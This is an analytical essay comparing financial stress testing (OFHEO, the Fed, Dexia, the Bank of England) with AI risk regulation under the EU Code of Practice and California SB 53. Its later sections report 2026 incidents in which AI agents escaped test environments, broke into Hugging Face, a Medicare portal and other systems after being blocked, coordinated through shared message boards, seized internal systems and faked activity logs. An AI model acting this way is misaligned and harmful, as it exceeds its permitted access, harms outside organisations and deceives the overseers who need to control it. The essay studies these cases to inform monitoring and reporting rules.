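American regulators had tied capital requirements to a stress test once before, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. From 2002 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) calculated each quarter whether they could survive ten years of a bad housing market. Three prominent economists wrote that if the companies met this standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". By the companies' reported figures, both met it easily in all 24 quarters through June 2008. In September the government took them over, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

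*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the scenario. The study covers 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. To isolate the model's error, the researchers ran it with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. It still predicted that only about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default within two years. The actual figures were about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

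OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, even though borrowers had changed. In the older data, someone who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut its errors by about half after 2006. If the re-estimated model had also included information such as credit scores, it would have shown a shortage of capital about a year earlier than the original test could.

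The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed house prices would fall 11 percent from their peak, but they fell 18 percent. Worse, it assumed prices would rise for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become more likely to default. The law based the test on the worst losses that a sizeable region had suffered, so OFHEO copied the path of prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, and that regional experience did not include a nationwide fall.

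Using the actual fall in prices, the improved model would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, but nobody could have known then how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because a scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible might have cost more than it saved. OFHEO's failure to improve the model is harder to excuse, because it already had the data to do so.

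The calculation also left out loans the companies had not yet made, and mortgages from 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, policymakers had considered including future loans but decided against it because they would have had to guess how many loans the companies would make and to whom.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

OFHEO may have left its model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish every detail, so any change meant a cumbersome public procedure. The Fed is now opening up its own stress tests. On 30 September 2026, its board voted 6 to 1 to invite comments on scenarios and models each year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

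Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he had warned that disclosure would let banks game the tests and provide "illusory comfort". If a bank knows that the model assigns a low loss rate to a certain kind of loan, it can make more of those loans, including the riskiest ones. Barr also feared that the tests would stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he cited a decision from that February as an example. While the models were out for comment, the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not change them.

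Banks reply that they can't plan their capital if the requirement jumps each year for reasons they can't see. The Fed expects the reforms to roughly halve those jumps, according to 鲍's report on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Outsiders may also find mistakes in a published model. OFHEO's experience is discouraging here, because its model was public throughout and still went out of date. But a secret model can also go out of date, and fewer people are able to notice.

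Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, proposes using stress tests to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, and no longer using them to set capital requirements. Banks would then gain less from gaming the results, but supervisors would lose an automatic way to make a weak bank raise capital.

### Dexia and the direction of interest rates

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority tested 90 banks, concentrating on their capital and not checking whether they could keep borrowing. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia finished with a capital ratio of about 10 percent, twice the pass mark. But Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew as they grew worried about its holdings of southern European government debt. In October the Belgian and French governments broke it up.

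American scenarios had a different gap before March 2023. The Fed usually built its main scenario around a deep recession in which interest rates fall or stay near zero. Many recessions follow this pattern, but it makes banks with long-term bonds look safe. The 2026 scenario still has the yield on ten-year government bonds falling by 1.8 percentage points. If a bank's bonds lose 6 percent of their value for each point that rates rise, $100 billion of them would gain about $11 billion in this scenario and lose about the same amount if rates rose by 1.8 points instead.

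Silicon Valley Bank would not have taken part in the Fed's test until 2024, so a better scenario would not have caught its weakness directly. Still, its case shows that a more severe scenario can hide a weakness, because a deeper recession with even lower interest rates would have raised the projected value of the bank's bonds.

### Firms that react to one another

The Bank of England (2024) tried to capture the reactions that ordinary tests leave out. For its system-wide exploratory scenario, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms what they would do during two weeks of market turmoil. In the scenario, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 crisis. Corporate bond prices fell sharply, and a hedge fund defaulted.

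In the first round, each firm reported its losses, its need for cash and what it would buy or sell. The Bank compared the answers and added them up. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, and asked them what they would do next. The second round therefore included some of the risk the firms had created.

Firms outside banking needed about £94 billion to meet collateral demands. Many expected to borrow more through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. But banks did not plan to lend as much as these firms expected, and some would not have renewed existing loans. Each firm's plan might look sensible if tested separately, but the plans could not all work together.

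The gilt market held up, partly because pension funds' borrowing vehicles now keep larger reserves, as the authorities required after 2022. However, pension schemes sold company bonds to top up those reserves, which moved some of the pressure to the company bond market, and that market seized up.

The Bank stresses that the exercise was not a forecast. Firms described what they thought they would do, and they might behave differently in a real panic. The two-week scenario was also too short for loans to go bad, and most firms in the sample were large. The results also depended on the starting date. Hedge funds were lending cash in the gilt repo market in October 2023, when the Bank took its data, but were large borrowers by November 2024, when it reported.

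In December 2025 the Bank of England launched another exercise, on private markets, where investment funds buy companies or lend to them without using public exchanges. One aim, according to its *System-wide exploratory scenario* page, is to find out whether firms' interactions in these markets could reduce the supply of finance to British companies. The Bank published the scenario in June 2026 in *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026).

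The Bank could do this without defining systemic risk because it named particular markets and studied whether they would keep working. Naming those markets still meant choosing which system matters, but the choice was narrow enough for people with different definitions to accept.

### The Code of Practice's procedure

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses scenarios, but within a procedure that the developer runs itself. A provider that signs the safety and security chapter works through several steps:

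1. It identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, including the Code's four specified risks.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk, describing how the harm could come about. For cyber offence, one might involve a small criminal group that uses the model to break into a supplier of hospital software.
3. It tests the model, studies outside evidence and models the path from the model's abilities to the harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words.
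4. It sets risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. A low tier for cyber offence might be finding known flaws in software, and a high one might be completing an attack on a well-defended company without human help. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

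The steps are less separate in practice than on paper, because providers normally set the tiers in a general framework before they test a particular model.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the Code was final, shows how the last two steps can work. Under its own framework, the company had promised stricter safeguards for any model in a tier defined by the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Its tests neither established nor ruled out that the model had reached this tier, so Anthropic released it with the stricter safeguards. The company could use the tier to make a decision without an agreed figure for the danger, though it had both written the tier and judged the evidence.

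In bank stress tests, the Fed writes the scenario, runs the models and applies a minimum set by regulation. Under the Code, the AI provider does the equivalent work, and the EU's AI Office reviews its reports. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must assign within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating ownership from assurance means that the managers responsible for a risk aren't the only ones checking it. But a provider that wants a good result can still write scenarios in which the attackers are unskilled and give up when the model refuses. Scenarios written by outsiders would be a better check, especially if the provider did not see them while training the model.

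### Agreeing on an event

If three hospitals use the same AI model to sort emergency patients, an economist would see a systemic risk, but the AI Act may not cover it and California's definition leaves it out. People who disagree about the definition can still work out what would happen if the model stopped for a day. They would need to know how many patients arrive, how many the staff can sort by hand and whether other hospitals could take the rest. If the hospitals could not cope, they can train staff in a manual procedure without first settling whether the outage would legally count as a systemic risk.

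This advantage is smaller under the Code than in bank supervision. A provider identifies the systemic risks before it writes scenarios, so a provider that decides an outage isn't systemic never has to write a scenario for it. The dispute over the definition therefore still affects which scenarios are written. Regulators could avoid this by giving every large provider the same few scenarios, including outages, as the Fed gives every large bank the same recession scenario.

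Someone would still have to choose those scenarios, and people would disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about the definition. A regulator worried about weapons would choose different scenarios from one worried about discrimination. But agreeing on five or ten scenarios is easier than agreeing on a concept, because the list can include some from each side.

No set of scenarios will include an event that nobody has thought of. Reverse stress tests help a little, since people who start from a failure may find causes they would not have reached by imagining shocks, but they still find only causes they can imagine. Regulators can partly compensate by requiring protections that work whatever the cause, such as more capital for banks or manual procedures for hospitals.

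### From a scenario to a loss in AI

The hospital outage is fairly easy to turn into a number because hospitals count their patients. Most AI scenarios are harder. In the example of the criminal group, a provider might estimate that such groups will use its model in 20 attempted attacks a year, that 5 percent will succeed and that each success will cause $200 million in damage:

20 × 0.05 × $200 million = $200 million a year

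If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $7 million to $5.4 billion. The provider would also have to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without its model, a number that is also uncertain.

OFHEO's model was wrong by a factor of four or five, which counts as a spectacular failure in finance. Frame and colleagues could measure the error and show how to reduce it because there were records of whether a great many mortgages had defaulted. AI developers have no comparable record of harms, and there is no generally accepted method for converting a model's score on a hacking test into expected damage. Nobody else could therefore show that a provider's estimate was ten times too low, even if the provider reported it to the dollar.

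Working backwards from the harm avoids some of this difficulty. The provider can list the steps the criminals would have to take to shut down the hospitals' software, then test which of them they could manage only with the model's help. If the model supplies the only skill they lacked, the provider has a reason for stricter safeguards even if nobody can estimate the damage. The provider can repeat the test on each new model, but must still decide how much help is too much.

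## What have AI incidents shown about recognising risk after the fact?

Until 2026, AI developers had few real events to compare with their scenarios. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Nobody had chosen those organisations as targets, and the two developers discovered most of the break-ins weeks or months later.

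### The break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and ran them in an environment that was meant to be closed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them complete the test. They copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

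In June another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had blocked the agent from accessing certain information. The agent retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

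*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, across three incidents, Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no connection. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

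| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | From April |
| When the developer noticed | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| When the affected party learned of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | 27 July for two organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
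| When the authorities learned of it | OpenAI says it contacted them, but gives no date | Signals directorate on 15 September, prime minister's office on 19 September | Anthropic gives no date |
| Delay before the developer noticed | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Delay before the affected party knew | At most 5 days | 84 days | 3 days more than the developer |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Most of the Australian dates come from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament and that Information Age sets out in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The other dates come mainly from the developers.

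OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Mission Local reports that the review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it covered only 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the events of May. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence about what OpenAI should have noticed comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

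### Signs before the attack

According to that account, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system in May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the shared system. Staff took the system offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood that the agents were communicating.

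OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight probably makes the notes from May look more ominous than they did at the time. It matters less in judging the signs from July, because agents' control of an internal system was serious whatever happened next.

No regulator is known to have had this information. Supervisors had recorded 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank, but here the warning signs were inside the company. A regulator could still have drawn some conclusions from public sources. The EU's Code of Practice had listed cyber offence and loss of control among its specified risks a year earlier. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test from April in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed environment.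 The model escaped, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet.

This was enough to justify asking developers to prove that their test environments were closed, but not to predict an attack on Hugging Face. The kind of inspection also matters. A model entered a real system in only about one in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic reviewed, so an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding such a run. An inspector who checked whether the test machines could reach the internet could have found the fault before any model used it. Anthropic says that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs would have revealed the problem sooner. A simple check would have been less effective at OpenAI, where the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about.

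### Systemic, catastrophic or neither

Article 3(65) of the AI Act and California's SB 53 both define risks rather than events, so an incident that does little damage can still be evidence of a risk that meets either definition.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 3(65)** | | | |
| Specific to the most advanced models? | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
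| Significant impact on the EU market? | Disputable; limited damage so far | None known | Unknown, as Anthropic has not named the organisations |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain? | Arguable | Not shown | Not shown |
| **California** | | | |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion? | No | No | No |
| Single incident with a listed cause? | Yes, an unsupervised cyberattack | Yes | Probably, taking each separately |

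The attack on Hugging Face best fits the idea that danger grows with capability, because the agents found unknown flaws and shared what they learned. The other break-ins were simpler. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and Anthropic's models exploited faults such as weak passwords. If older models could do the same, the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. But one of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a way in, and older models may have lacked that persistence even if they could use the same techniques.

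The condition about the value chain is hard to apply to a research model that only OpenAI can build on. But customers build on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has some of the same abilities.

None of these incidents was systemic in the financial sense because, as with Barings, no chain of failures followed. The Hugging Face incident comes closest to showing how one could start, because so many developers download models from the site. If agents had altered popular models there, the damage could have reached everyone who used them, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Both companies also had the same weakness in their testing. They switched off the models' safeguards and relied on the test environment to contain them.

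By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The absence of a disaster among them is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of 100 incidents had an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, the probability of seeing none would be 37 percent. A hundred incidents without a disaster make a very high chance of disaster unlikely, but they are too few to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

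### Duties to report

The AI Act and SB 53 both require developers to tell the authorities about certain incidents.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | A cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The AI Office |
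| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The Code's deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and California's come from Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

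The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the values it learned in training) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; a loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls. The last kind requires no injury, and Mission Local reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs. But it also reports that the duty to report covers only incidents outside an evaluation. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

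Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could mention a near miss, but the developer decides what its assessment concludes.

European law is less settled. OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to pass messages. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown that the episode did measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", and that the AI Act does not make clear how grave an incident must be to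 require one.

Lawyers also dispute whether the duties cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as he thought had happened with Hugging Face. On that view, a provider's duty to assess a risk might begin only after the risk has caused an incident. However, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Article 55 already requires providers to assess risks from developing their models. It also reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission expects to open formal investigations in December or January.

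Reporting deadlines would have shortened only part of the delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to email the agency. A 15-day deadline would have brought that email forward by about two weeks, and a 5-day deadline by about three and a half weeks. Within three days of finding the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, so almost all of its delay came from not looking for incidents sooner. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

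Monitoring can shorten this part of the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told Australian legislators OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing. He said this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. A duty to report near misses would work best with a trigger that doesn't depend on harm, such as any unauthorised entry by a model into an outside system. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, but they could also see patterns across companies that no single company could.

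### Containing a failure

A central bank can often address the cause of a panic, because a loan to a sound bank removes depositors' reason to run. The bank stays open, and its customers can still make payments.

An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, which stops the model from doing further harm but doesn't retrieve anything the model has copied. Switching off can also be slow. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack on Hugging Face and locked away their weights. On 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, it found and shut down another version.

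Switching off a model interrupts a service, whereas emergency lending keeps one going. If hospitals use the model to sort emergency patients, the developer may have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and causing an outage. But switching off a model creates less moral hazard than a rescue, because the developer loses revenue.

A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. It can delete its own copy and ask platforms to do the same, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using, changing and sharing them. The remaining option is to protect the possible victims. Those at risk of hacking can repair software and change passwords, as Hugging Face did with some of the stolen login details, but protecting a population against a new pathogen would take much longer.

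These measures all depend on somebody noticing the failure. A bank run is obvious within hours because customers are asking for their money, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

### Waiting for harm

Anabtawi and Schwarcz's argument for planning to contain failures therefore applies only in part. Waiting for harm before acting is easiest to defend when a developer hosts the model, monitors it closely and can switch it off without hurting the people who depend on it. Publishing a model's weights makes waiting hardest to defend, because the developer has already lost its main means of control by the time a serious harm appears.

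The case against acting on speculation is still serious. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California called the dangers behind SB 1047, the state's vetoed AI safety bill, "hypothetical". Anyone can imagine a disaster, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any rule. Such rules are certain to impose burdens and may target the wrong thing. Governor Gavin Newsom argued in his veto message that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents involved the oldest of the three models, and a misunderstanding about internet access made it possible.

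Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, now says the bill's critics were wrong, and he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The critics were wrong to dismiss the escape of a model as science fiction, but the bill was mainly about mass deaths and crippled infrastructure, and nothing like that has happened. One of its best-known requirements, a way to shut a model down, would have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but didn't realise it needed to. The bill's outside audits might have helped more, if the auditors had examined the test environments.

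The incidents have made some rules less speculative than they were in 2024, because regulators can now cite actual break-ins when they require developers to check test environments, monitor agents and report unauthorised access. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, which a smaller developer could not afford. Continuous monitoring should cost less than searching years of records afterwards. The incidents are weaker evidence for restricting published weights, since none of them involved a published model. Regulators who want to act before published weights cause harm still have to rely on tests of what models can do and on judgement about how people would use them.
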